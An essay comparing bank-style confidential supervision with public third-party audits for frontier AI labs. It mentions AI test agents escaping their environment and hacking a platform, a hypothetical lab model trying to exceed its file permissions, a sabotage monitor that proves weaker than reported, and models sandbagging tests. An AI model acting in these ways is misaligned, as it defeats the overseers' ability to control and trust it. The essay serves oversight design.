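# Confidential supervisory examination and public audits for frontier AI labs

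## How bank examination works and how it differs from an audit

Bank examination is the inspection of a bank by government officials who can read almost all of its records, question its staff and require it to change how it works. In the United States, the officials give the bank a report of their findings and a grade, and keep both from the public. Examination is the main tool of bank supervision, which is oversight by officials who have a right to non-public information and discretion over how to act on it.

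Some people who work on AI policy want governments to oversee frontier AI labs in the same way. These companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Oversight should catch two dangers. People could use a model to do great harm, for instance by attacking computer networks or building a biological weapon, or a model could act against its developers' intentions in ways they miss or can't stop. Either can arise inside the lab, before the public has access to the model.

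Others would rather have independent auditors check the labs and publish their conclusions. Another proposal would place private evaluators inside the labs under contract and let them publish their findings. These proposals are hard to compare without defining "examination" and "audit", which are very different jobs in banking but nearly interchangeable words in ordinary speech.

Three federal agencies do most of the examining. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and examines national banks. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, examines bank holding companies (the parent firms that own banks) and state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when a bank fails, examines most other state banks, alongside state regulators. These three agencies and the federal agency for credit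 unions grade more than 8,500 institutions, according to Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026).

These agencies also write rules, but rulemaking is separate from supervision. In *Evolving Bank Supervision*, a speech he gave as acting head of the OCC, Hsu (2024) compared regulation to speed limits and supervision to safe driving. An examiner's job is to notice when a bank follows the rules but still operates unsafely, just as a driver can stay under the speed limit and still drive dangerously.

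### The examination cycle

Federal statutes give the OCC the power to examine national banks and require it to do so, generally at least once every 12 to 18 months (OCC, *Examinations*). Small banks are examined about as often as that minimum requires. In September 2026, regulators estimated that up to 188 more community banks might qualify for the 18-month interval (Sanneh, *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle*, 2026). If a small bank is in satisfactory condition, examiners read its quarterly financial filings between visits and have little other contact with it.

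The largest banks are examined continuously. According to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 page *Approaches to Bank Supervision*, each of the eight largest and most complex American banks had a team, typically of 15 to 20 examiners, who covered only that bank. Each year, each bank went through about 27 examinations of its own and about 20 "horizontal" ones, which cover the same topic at several banks at once. Examiners met the bank's managers frequently, sometimes daily. The Federal Reserve has since moved toward fewer and narrower horizontal reviews, so the current numbers are probably lower.

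An examination of a large bank follows a tight schedule. The Federal Reserve's *Large Financial Institution (LFI) Supervision Operating Manual* (2022) gives the schedule for joint examinations by the Fed teams responsible for different groups of large banks.

Planning begins 8 to 12 weeks before the examination opens. The examiners in charge write a memo on what they want to find out and why, and a steering group of senior supervisors approves it. At least 37 days before the examination opens, the bank receives an entry letter that states the scope and lists the documents and meetings the examiners want. The bank usually sends the documents about a week before the opening date.

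During the on-site phase, examiners read those documents, interview staff and test whether the bank's processes work as described. They may check a sample of transactions, such as loan files, against the bank's own policy. Some reviews follow the same steps entirely off-site.

Examination staff then debate the findings, which takes longer than an outsider might expect. Within seven days of the last day on site, each examiner writes a memo of conclusions. The examiner in charge may comment on the memo but not edit it, and must record any disagreement in a separate document. Staff keep a running file of how each proposed finding changes as it moves up the hierarchy, and they test the findings in formal meetings before sending them to the bank. Staff who dissent can put their view on record and take it to a contact outside their own chain of command. The bank sees none of this material and receives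 only the entry letter, the final letter, and agendas or slides from meetings.

Supervisors send the final letter to the bank's board of directors and senior management within 60 days of the end of the on-site work. For the largest banks, the letter includes an overall verdict of satisfactory, needs improvement or unsatisfactory. The bank has 45 days to respond with a plan for fixing whatever the examiners criticized, and the supervisors then have 30 days to say whether the plan is good enough. Up to 135 days can therefore pass between the examiners' last day on site and an agreed plan, and the repairs may take much longer. Once the bank reports that it has fixed the problem, examiners return to check.

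Examiners monitor the bank continuously between examinations. They read the reports that managers prepare for themselves and the board, along with the findings of internal auditors, and meet executives to ask about them. This keeps their picture of the bank up to date and lets them change the examination plan when something looks wrong. At the largest banks, monitoring can include an "in-depth review" of a narrow topic. Under the same manual, such a review cannot itself produce a formal finding. It can only lead supervisors to open an examination or satisfy them that they don't need one.

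The OCC assigns resident examiners to work full-time at the largest national banks, often from a desk on the bank's premises, and rotates them periodically so that they stay objective. According to Hsu, the 2008 financial crisis exposed the weakness of relying mainly on one on-site team per bank, because the biggest banks had grown too large and complex for any single team. The agencies responded by giving more weight to specialist teams, for example in cyber risk or liquidity, that compare many banks.

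### Ratings

Examiners sum up their view of a bank in a rating. The common system, CAMELS, is named for the six things it grades: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (the ability to pay out cash when customers want it) and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners rate each component from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). They also give the bank a composite rating on the same scale, which reflects their overall judgment and need not equal the average of the six. A composite rating of 1 or 2 means the bank is sound, a 3 means supervisors are worried, and a 4 or 5 means they think it could well fail.

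The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which the agencies agree on common standards, finished the first comprehensive revision of CAMELS in 30 years on December 4, 2026. The new version keeps the basic structure and ties the grades more closely to factors that materially affect a bank's finances (FFIEC, 2026). Each agency still has to adopt it. The OCC's examiners will keep using the old version until the OCC adopts the new one (Newsroom America, *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System*, 2026).

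The Federal Reserve uses a different system for holding companies with $100 billion or more in assets, with three components and no composite number. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments* (June 2026) lists the components as capital planning and positions, liquidity risk management and positions, and governance and controls. The banks inside these groups still have their own CAMELS ratings. The holding company cares most about whether its grades qualify it as "well managed", because legal privileges depend on that status. After the Federal Reserve changed the definition in January, about 80 percent of large banks had that status in the June report, according to Campbell's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* (2026).

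Capital and liquidity have agreed measures, although people dispute the right levels. Governance and controls, which covers matters such as cybersecurity, risk management and whether the board is doing its job, has far fewer, so the grade depends heavily on the judgment of experienced examiners. This part of the system would carry over most directly to an AI lab, where the main concerns are not financial.

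### From a private letter to a public order

A rating describes the bank's condition. Examiners issue findings to make the bank act. The standard finding is the matter requiring attention (MRA), a written requirement that the bank correct a specific weakness. The Federal Reserve also has a more urgent version, the matter requiring immediate attention. A finding generally describes the weakness and the criteria examiners will use to decide whether the bank has fixed it. If the bank does nothing, examiners can use the written record to build a case for enforcement.

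The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) summarizes an OCC and FDIC rule, effective November 2, 2026, on how serious a weakness must be before an examiner can issue a matter requiring attention (MRA). An examiner may issue an MRA for a practice that departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation and could reasonably be expected to materially harm the bank's financial condition or present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. An examiner may also issue one if the harm has already happened or if the bank has actually violated banking law. For anything less, the examiner can offer a "supervisory observation", which the bank may ignore and need not show to its board. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or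 Unsound Practices”* (2026).

This test covers only harm to the bank itself or to the fund that insures its depositors. The worst harms from an AI model would mostly fall on people with no connection to the lab, and they could happen while the lab was in excellent financial health. A legislature that copied the bank rule word for word would therefore get a supervisor who watches for harm to the lab rather than harm to the public.

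An "unsafe or unsound practice" is a more serious finding than an MRA and can serve as the legal basis for most of the heavier measures. An MRA requires harm that could reasonably be expected, while an unsafe or unsound practice requires harm that is likely or has already occurred. The OCC (2026) and the FDIC explain in the rule's preamble that an agency that establishes such a practice can order the bank to cease and desist and can fine the bank or individuals connected with it. The FDIC can also end the bank's deposit insurance, which few banks could survive.

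### The law of secrecy

The public can't see most of this ladder. Examination reports, ratings and correspondence between bank and supervisor are "confidential supervisory information". Freedom of information law lets the agencies withhold them, and the agencies' own rules also bind the bank, which can't advertise even an excellent rating. Under the OCC's current rule, a bank needs the agency's prior approval to disclose such material, with some listed exceptions, and the rule refers to criminal penalties for people who break it.

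The OCC (2026) gave two reasons for secrecy when it proposed changes to this rule in August 2026. First, supervisors need to criticize bluntly and banks need to share bad news, and both would hold back if they expected the public to read the exchange. Second, disclosing a bank's weakness could drive away customers and investors and might set off a run that brings the bank down.

But in the same document, the OCC argued that its current rule "over prioritizes confidentiality" and makes it harder for the public to hold the agency to account. The proposal would let a bank share supervisory information without approval in six situations, such as merger talks or the hiring of a senior executive, with safeguards such as a signed confidentiality agreement. It would also drop the reference to criminal penalties. The FDIC has made a similar proposal, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC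 Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information*. Access would expand mainly to business partners and other government bodies, and neither proposal would open examination reports to the general public.

Final enforcement orders are the main exception to confidentiality, because a statute requires the agencies to publish them. A consent order is secret while the bank and the OCC are negotiating it, and the bank may not release the draft, but the order becomes public once both have signed it.

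The agencies also publish totals of their findings. At the end of 2025, the eight largest American banks had a total of 121 open Federal Reserve findings, an average of about 15 per bank. Outsiders can't tell how many each bank had or what the findings were about.

### One finding on its way up

Harlow National is a hypothetical bank with $8 billion in assets and a composite rating of 2. A third of its loans are on office buildings. Examiners pull 60 loan files and find that Harlow renewed 22 of the loans using appraisals made before local rents fell. If those buildings are now worth much less, Harlow has been setting aside too little for losses.

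The examiners issue a matter requiring attention (MRA), which requires Harlow to get new appraisals on its larger office loans within six months and recalculate its reserves. (If office loans were a small part of Harlow's business, the same outdated appraisals probably wouldn't meet the 2026 standard for an MRA, and the examiners could only make an observation.) The board reads the letter, and management sends a plan. Six months later, the examiners return and find that half the appraisals are done, but the buildings that look worst still haven't been appraised.

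Now they lower the ratings for asset quality and management, and the composite falls from 2 to 3. This raises Harlow's deposit insurance bill, because the FDIC charges riskier banks more and uses the rating as one measure of risk. Under the schedule that took effect in 2023, a bank of Harlow's size with a composite of 1 or 2 pays between 5 and 18 cents a year, before adjustments, on each $100 of its assessment base (roughly, assets minus equity). With a 3, the range is 8 to 32 cents. If Harlow's base is $7.2 billion and its rate goes from 7 cents to 12, it pays an extra $3.6 million a year.

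The limits on expansion may hurt more. Harlow had planned to buy a smaller neighbor, but its lawyers advise it to shelve the application because regulators weigh the buyer's condition when they decide on a merger. If Harlow's parent is a financial holding company, which can own businesses such as insurance underwriters, the parent must now sign an agreement with the Federal Reserve to fix the problem. Until it has fixed the problem, it needs permission to acquire more businesses of that kind. Examinations also become more frequent, perhaps every six months.

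Harlow's depositors and shareholders don't know about the downgrade, and the neighboring bank hears only that Harlow has "reconsidered its strategy". Securities law still requires a listed bank to report the underlying facts, such as mounting losses on office loans.

If Harlow still delays, the OCC might next ask its directors to sign a memorandum of understanding, a private written commitment. The next step is a consent order, which is public. It would be the first public sign of Harlow's problem, perhaps two years after an examiner opened the loan files. If Harlow's conduct is reckless and meets further conditions, such as causing more than a minimal loss, the OCC can also impose fines, which the statute caps for this class of misconduct at $25,000 a day before inflation adjustments. A fall to a composite rating of 4 would put Harlow on the FDIC's list of problem banks. The FDIC publishes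 the number of banks on that list but never names them.

The most severe measure is closure. If losses wipe out nearly all of Harlow's capital, the OCC shuts the bank and appoints the FDIC as receiver, usually on a Friday evening so that another bank can reopen the branches on Monday.

Supervisors had discretion at almost every step in this case. When a bank ignores a finding, examiners may lower its rating and the agency may seek an order, but they can also write another letter and give the bank more time. The law requires action only late, when measured capital falls below set levels. An AI supervisor would have no comparable measure, at least for now, so more would depend on whether officials were willing to act on their own judgment.

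### What an auditor does instead

In a third-party audit, a body that is neither the firm nor its regulator checks the firm's claims and practices against a standard. The most familiar kind is the audit of financial statements, which any large bank goes through every year in addition to its examinations.

A company hires its own auditor. If the company is listed on an American exchange, a committee of its board selects the accounting firm, agrees on the fee and can replace the firm. Like examiners, auditors work from samples and tests, but they address a narrower question, which is whether the accounts present the company's finances fairly, in all material respects, under accepted accounting principles. The auditor's opinion appears in the public annual report. The auditor's working papers stay private, as do many of its more pointed comments to the board committee.

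A clean opinion is therefore not a judgment of whether the company is well run. An auditor can give one to a bank that takes reckless risks, so long as the accounts describe those risks truthfully. KPMG signed a clean opinion on the 2022 accounts of Silicon Valley Bank's parent company on February 24, 2023, and the bank failed on March 10. The accounts had disclosed large unrealized losses on the bank's bonds. Critics think KPMG should have added a warning that the bank might not survive, and they may be right, but evaluating the bank's strategy was part of the examiners' job, not the auditor's.

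Examiners also read audit reports as part of their monitoring. When the Federal Reserve considers a bank's internal auditors effective, it now relies more on them to confirm that the bank has fixed a problem.

In the debate over AI, a "public audit" usually means a third-party audit whose conclusions are public, along with as much of the evidence as is safe to release. This is more ambitious than a financial audit, and it would have to cover practices, such as how a lab tests a model before using it internally. No standards for judging those practices are yet as settled as accounting principles.

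### Four features that come apart

Bank examination and auditing each combine at least four separate choices, as a comparison with nuclear inspection helps to show. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses American nuclear power plants, posts resident inspectors at every operating plant.

| | Who appoints and pays | Is access a legal right? | Is presence continuous? | Who sees the results |
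|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank examiner | A public agency appoints; at the OCC, fees on banks cover the cost | Yes, by statute | At the largest banks; small banks get periodic visits | The bank and its supervisors; the public sees final orders and industry totals |
| Nuclear resident inspector | A public agency appoints; fees on plant owners cover most of the cost | Yes, by statute and license | Yes, on site | The public, apart from security-sensitive material |
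| Company auditor | The company's board appoints; the company pays | Mostly by contract | No; yearly, with lighter quarterly reviews at listed companies | The public sees the opinion; the board sees more |

Money is a weaker dividing line than it first appears, since national banks and nuclear plants pay for their own oversight just as audited companies do. The difference is who controls the relationship. A bank can't bargain over the OCC's fee or dismiss an examiner who asks awkward questions. (It can sometimes change its charter and so move to a different agency, which is a slower and much more conspicuous way of getting rid of one.)

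An examiner's legal right of access matters most when a bank refuses to hand over documents, because the examiner can compel it to produce them. An auditor who is refused documents can only qualify the opinion, decline to give one or resign. Any of these would badly embarrass a listed company, but the auditor still wouldn't have the documents.

Examiners don't need to be continuously present to have legal power. A community bank examined once every 18 months is under the same kind of authority as a bank with a resident team. Deep access doesn't require secrecy either. Nuclear inspectors have a permanent presence and a legal right of access, and their agency publishes their reports. Bank regulators defend secrecy because they believe it encourages candor and helps prevent runs. Anyone who wants the same secrecy for AI labs needs to show that those reasons apply there too.

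An embedded evaluator is a private outsider who works inside an AI lab with access close to an employee's. The role has some of a resident bank examiner's closeness to the firm, but the evaluator gets access by contract, as an auditor does, and may publish.

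## The case for examining AI labs as banks are examined

The main legal argument for supervising AI labs comes from Peter Wills's *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025). Wills acknowledges that supervision is dangerous, because supervisors hold real power, sometimes with little oversight of their own. He therefore wants governments to use it only where no other kind of regulation could achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risk of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision has a real chance of working. He thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions.

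A shorter version, *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, argues for supervision because the technology changes faster than legislators can write rules for it, and labs understand it much better than governments do. Strict rules written now could block useful work and still miss the real danger. But if officials wait, they may know too little to act when the danger arrives. Supervision lets a government learn first and intervene later. For this to work, officials need a right to information, so that they aren't guessing, and discretion over how to use it, so that they can do more than watch.

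In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's test agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Since then, many of the most serious risks, which Wills called speculative, look less so. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026) writes that teams inside OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks before any outsider knew. A supervisor with access to the company's internal records could have seen those signs too, though it might not have understood them. August herself draws a different lesson and calls for compulsory incident reports and independent audits that cover test environments.

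That disagreement shows that Wills's condition about access to information is the easiest to dispute, since a law could also give independent auditors a right of access to labs. Auditors would still lack the authority to act on what they found. The case for supervision therefore depends on whether someone outside the lab needs to be able to stop it quickly, using their own judgment where no existing rule dictates the decision.

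### What the law would do

Wills proposes that the legislature ban developers from certain activities, such as training a frontier model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submit to supervision. A lab that refused to let examiners in would lose the right to do its main work, much as a bank can't operate without a charter.

Developers would first send regular reports on their activities, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could then ask for more information, sit in on internal meetings and interview employees at any level. They would also learn about models that a lab uses internally and hasn't announced.

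At first, supervisors might do little more than spread good safety practices from one lab to another. If they found a serious risk, Wills would let them delay or undo a deployment, require changes to the system or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's license. Undoing a deployment would work for a model that runs on the lab's own computers, because the lab can switch it off, but it would do little about a model that people have already downloaded.

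Other supporters have proposed an institution to hold these powers. Two professors at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School called bank supervision the best framework for AI labs in a May 2026 op-ed, quoted in a hostile blog post, *Experts Everywhere* (2026). They suggested an agency funded by industry fees. The Senate would confirm its leaders and the president could remove them, but its expert staff would have some protection from daily politics. Hughes (2026), a co-founder of Facebook, also wants a new supervisory office, with a team at each frontier lab from the early stages of a model's design. Hughes made the proposal in *AI Companies Need "Close Supervision"*, a *Financial Times* article that Al Bayan published in Arabic. It was a response to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had cited bank supervision as a precedent for giving outside experts desks inside labs.

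The main rival proposal in Washington is an industry-funded body under federal supervision, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Thomas (2026), who proposed such a body for AI in April, reported in July that Google and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had backed the idea. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us...*, argues from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

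### Why a dedicated team should watch all the time

Most regulated firms file reports and receive occasional inspections. Large banks and nuclear plants are the main exceptions, and most of the reasons for treating them differently also apply to AI labs.

A firm that knows what its regulator will ask, and when, can prepare its answers, but it's much harder to prepare for an examiner who can demand any document at any time. Banks have a long record of getting around fixed requirements. It isn't clear that labs would do so as readily, but they have a lot of money at stake in their next model.

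Complexity is another reason. Keeping up with a large bank takes several people working full-time. An AI lab is also large and complicated, and even its own researchers can't fully explain why its models behave as they do.

Problems can also develop quickly. A bank that appears sound at one annual visit can be failing before the next. At a lab, the worst problems may come before a model's release, while staff are using it to write code and run experiments. The model could corrupt the training of its successor, or a spy could steal it. An inspection at the public launch would come too late to prevent either.

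Bank-style examination is expensive, so it makes sense only where accidents could do great harm and the firms are few. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that five to ten American firms produce frontier systems. If each had a team of 20, the size of the larger Federal Reserve teams at the biggest banks, examining them all would take at most 200 examiners, plus specialists and support staff. The cost to the labs could be a bigger problem. Julie Andersen Hill, a bank-law scholar and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, warned that continuous supervision may strengthen big firms that can absorb the expense and make it harder for small rivals to enter, according to ifeng's *Anthropic Proposes "Bank-Style Supervision"* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report.

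Governments may watch banks and nuclear plants closely because crises and accidents frightened voters, so the comparison with AI labs doesn't by itself show that the benefits of close supervision justify the cost.

Examiners' access to information matters much more than where they work. Nuclear inspectors need to be at the plant because much of what they check is physical. Bank examiners mostly read records, and while the OCC puts staff in the largest banks' offices, British regulators generally don't. A lab's incident logs, monitoring alerts and test results are also records, which examiners could read from a government office over a secure connection. The main exception is work on a model's internals, which examiners should probably do at the lab so that no second copy of the model exists for someone to steal.

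### Companies, models and principles

An examination team that follows one company needs a law that applies to companies, but some of the best-known AI proposals have applied to models. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. An amendment before the veto added a minimum training cost of $100 million.

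Ball and Ramakrishnan show the problem with that approach using OpenAI's next release, o1, which came out the same month. Much of o1's improvement came from using more computing power after training, to "think" about each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. A law could instead target dangerous properties directly, but labs would then have a reason not to look for them.

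Their alternative is a law that applies to any developer that spent more than a set amount, for illustration $1 billion, on advanced AI research in the past year or plans to in the current one. They think AI is more like banking than drug manufacturing. Once a drug has left the factory, nothing the company does is likely to make that pill more dangerous, so it makes sense to regulate the product. But a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Similarly, an AI lab might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to check on safety, and testing its models would not reveal either failure.

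A lab could try to escape a law aimed at the biggest spenders by splitting its spending among several companies. Courts and bank regulators already know how to treat such companies as one, and with so few labs the trick would be easy to spot. Ball and Ramakrishnan take another objection more seriously. If dangerous capabilities spread to cheap models, the law will miss many of the people who could do harm. They reply that the leading labs will still create distinctive risks, but admit they have no very good answer for the rest.

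They consider duties ranging from simple disclosure to the intense oversight of nuclear plants, and don't argue for bank-style examination in particular. Their argument counts against one part of Wills's design, since his example of a trigger is a computing threshold. A spending threshold would fit his regime better.

The law must also set requirements for labs. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles, such as that developers must reduce risks to an acceptable level. A lab might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Regulators would judge whether the argument is sound, and some might work permanently in the lab's offices.

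This assumes that regulators can judge a lab's safety practices more easily than they can write detailed rules for them. That seems right for now, because even the labs are still working out what good practice is. But a broad principle does little unless someone competent checks how a lab applies it. Schuett and colleagues therefore want governments to build expertise urgently and make the requirements more specific as good practices emerge. They also want independent third parties to test models and verify labs' claims, so they see supervision and auditing as complements.

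### One examination of a hypothetical lab

Suppose Congress has passed such a law. Larkfield, an invented lab, spends $6 billion a year on AI research, and a team of 18 examiners monitors it. They read its incident log every day. In March they notice that an unreleased model, which Larkfield's engineers use to write training code, has twice tried to change files without permission. They focus the year's main examination on how Larkfield controls its internal models.

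If the agency copies the Federal Reserve's timetable, Larkfield gets an entry letter 37 days before the examination opens. The letter asks for:

- a list of every internal system the model can reach, with its permissions on each
- six months of alerts from the software that monitors the model, and a record of what staff did about them
- the safety case for using the model internally
- every draft of the evaluation report, including results that didn't make the final version
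- minutes of the board's risk committee.

Over three weeks, the examiners interview 25 people of their own choosing. They ask the manager who approved the model for internal use what convinced her it was safe. They also talk, without any bosses in the room, to the engineer who was on call during the second incident and to two researchers who had argued for more testing.

The examiners also rerun an internal evaluation. Larkfield had reported that its monitor caught 192 of 200 planted attempts at sabotage, or 96 percent. They write 200 new attempts and run them on Larkfield's computers, and the monitor catches 148, or 74 percent. Suppose a model made five attempts and the monitor had the same independent chance of catching each. The chance that at least one would get through is about 18 percent at the reported rate (1 − 0.96⁵) and 78 percent at the examiners' rate (1 − 0.74⁵). Nobody at Larkfield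 had lied, but its engineers had tuned the monitor on the same kinds of cases that they later used to test it.

The examiners also check whether the model attempts sabotage unprompted. It doesn't, but they give this result little weight because researchers have shown that frontier models can deliberately underperform on tests they recognize (noted in Mehta, 2026, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*).

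On the last day, Larkfield faces a surprise drill of a kind Hughes recommends. He wants labs to prove that staff can override a system or shut it down in scenarios they haven't seen. Larkfield states in its plan that its staff can cut the model off from every internal system in 10 minutes, but in the drill they take 50.

The examiners then grade Larkfield from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on each component.

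| Component | Main evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | The risk committee approved internal use before it saw the full evaluation | 3 |
| Model evaluation | The monitor's detection rate fell from 96 to 74 percent on new cases | 4 |
| Control of internal models | The model twice tried to exceed its permissions, and the shutdown was slow | 3 |
| Security | Few people can copy the model, and the lab logs every attempt | 2 |
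| Incident response | Staff investigated both incidents within a day | 2 |

The overall grade is 3. The confidential letter to Larkfield's board includes a finding like a bank's "matter requiring attention." Larkfield has 60 days to rebuild its test, using cases from people who don't work on the monitor. Until examiners have checked the new results, a human engineer must approve every change the model makes to training code. If Larkfield misses the deadline, the agency can take the model off that work or delay the next big training run.

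On the bank timetable, up to 135 days could pass before the two sides agree on a plan. By then, Larkfield might have used the model in question to help train its successor. A supervisor of AI labs would have to impose the temporary restriction within days and negotiate the lasting repair afterward.

A public audit with good access could have found the same weak monitor, but the examiners can also choose their own evidence and restrict the model immediately, without Larkfield's agreement. The examination works only if the agency employs people who can write 200 convincing sabotage attempts.

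### The objections

Wills lists most of the objections himself. Supervisors may defer too much to an industry that can pay them far more than the government does. Hackers may target them for the secrets they hold, since even if the models never leave the labs, the examiners' notes would describe every lab's weak points in one place. Companies may not know how to comply, and overzealous officials may block useful products. The objections that bear most directly on the law's design are that the supervisor's job will keep growing and that its officials will act arbitrarily.

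The agency's job could grow, because its access to everything in a lab would make it tempting to hand it every other worry about AI, including privacy, discrimination and jobs. Each addition might be reasonable alone, but together they would distract examiners from the few risks that justify such intrusive powers. Congress could limit the agency to severe risks and give the other problems to other regulators. It could also define which matters examiners may issue findings about, as the OCC and the FDIC did for banks in 2026.

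It would be better to limit examiners' findings to weaknesses that could reasonably contribute to severe harm to the public than to practices likely to cause a catastrophe. Under the stricter limit, examiners could do nothing about Larkfield's monitor, since nobody can show that a catastrophe is likely. The broader limit would exclude most privacy complaints but leave plenty of room for argument, so it would slow the growth of the examiners' job rather than prevent it.

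Concerns about arbitrary discretion are harder to answer, and Washington has already provided an example. In 2026 the administration revoked public access to Fable, then Anthropic's latest frontier model, because of security fears, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of companies at the government's request. In *What Should Be Done*, Dean Ball describes this as de facto licensing under an order that was supposed to create a voluntary testing program. He writes that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

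Opponents of supervision can fairly say that this is how official discretion over AI works in practice. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. Supporters can answer that the government exercised this power without a supervision statute, and that a statute could at least require written reasons, a deadline for each decision and a right of appeal. That answer is good but incomplete. Under the Wharton professors' plan, the president could still remove the agency's leaders, and protecting the staff won't help much if the leaders make the final decision. Confidentiality would also make favoritism harder to spot.

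Bank supervision has long involved disputes between bankers and officials, and these disputes shape financial policy. In *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2025) argue that this has important implications for administrative and constitutional law. Tarullo (2026), a former Federal Reserve governor, points out that Congress has never specified how safe supervisors should make banks. Congress can't want perfectly safe banks, because they would hardly lend. But because it hasn't stated a goal, people can blame supervisors for almost any bank failure.

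An AI supervisor would have the same problem, and no measure like bank capital (roughly, the cushion of shareholders' money that absorbs losses) to determine when it must act. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks who would set the criteria and decide that a model is safe enough under a proposal to make labs evaluate internal models before using them to build successors. Bank supervisors haven't settled this for their own industry. The Federal Reserve explained in May 2026 that its revised guidance on the risks of banks' models covers only traditional models and basic AI, and leaves generative and agentic AI to other practices.

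Mehta has tried to supply the missing numbers. His first measure, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do. It multiplies the computing power used in training by two scores between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model can act and one for how many systems and users it can affect. A model with 4 units of training compute, an autonomy score of 0.5 and a reach score of 0.1 would have a result of 4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2. If the lab connects it to many more systems and its reach score rises to 0.6, the result rises to 1.2, although the model itself hasn't changed.

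His second measure counts hours of expert testing and gives more weight to testers who are independent and have deeper access. With his illustrative weights, 1,000 hours by fully independent testers who can only question the model count as 200, while 300 hours by equally independent testers with full access to its internals count as 300. The third is a score from 0 to 1 for how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure. Worse results would bring tighter controls, much as riskier assets require a bank to hold more capital.

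These measures would help examiners decide where to look, but none can yet serve as an equivalent of a capital ratio. Mehta describes the access weights as placeholders, and hours of testing measure effort rather than safety. A model that recognizes a test could also get an undeservedly high score for consistency.

Supporters of supervision reasonably reply that poor measurement makes it even harder to write good rules. Bank examiners already grade governance and controls largely by judgment. But a lab can dispute a judgment more easily than a ratio, and a nervous official can always find a reason to delay action.

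A statute could force some decisions without a general measure of safety. Mehta would let a bad test result tighten controls immediately if the threshold was set in advance. Larkfield could commit to a detection rate of at least 90 percent before using its model on training code. When the examiners reran the test and got 74 percent, the model would automatically lose that permission, and any official who wanted to restore it would have to give written reasons.

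## The case for public third-party audits

Almost nobody outside Larkfield would learn that its monitor had failed. The hospitals that use its public models, the companies that insure them and the investors who fund the lab would carry on as if the 96 percent figure were true. Supporters of public audits want these groups to have the result too, because many of them can act on it without waiting for an official to decide.

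*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes this case in detail. It lists 48 authors, who don't necessarily agree with all of it. They include Ball and Ramakrishnan, whose argument for regulating companies rather than models also supports auditing whole companies. Several others work for organizations that test AI models, so they could gain if the market for audits grows.

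### What the auditors would examine

In this proposal, auditors would check whether a frontier AI lab's claims about safety and security are true, and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information". The auditors would be private companies or nonprofits. Governments would set minimum requirements for them and punish negligent or misleading work.

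Public third-party audits would cover misuse of a model, unintended harm, theft or sabotage of the lab's secrets, and harms from ordinary use, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. That remit is much wider than would be wise for a supervisor, but it's less worrying for auditors, who can criticize a lab but can't give it orders.

The auditors would study the company as a whole, because an accurate finding about one system can give a false picture of the lab. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways to make one:

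- The lab has many models, and the auditors test the famous one. An internal tool with wider permissions may be more dangerous.
- The lab changes the system after the test, for instance by connecting it to a new tool or relaxing a filter.
- Parts that are safe separately become unsafe together. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do damage when it carries out a long series of actions.
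- The lab guards its public product well but leaves its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) easier to steal. Thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier labs.

To avoid these errors, auditors would examine the lab's computing hardware and governance as well as its AI systems. They might discover an undisclosed training run from chip-usage records, or learn from interviews that staff routinely skip a check the written policy requires. The audit would cover nearly everything the examiners asked Larkfield for, including unreleased models and the decisions behind their use.

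### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how thorough it was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each requiring more access and more work than the last. The costs and dates below are their rough estimates from January 2026. The later dates assume that labs and funders invest in better methods.

| Level | Time | Main access, added to that of lower levels | Cost | Feasible |
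|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with some filters off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents and interviews | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to models' internals; samples of training and test logs; safety cases; decision records; staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
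| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; any process or decision; internal messages about safety; continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
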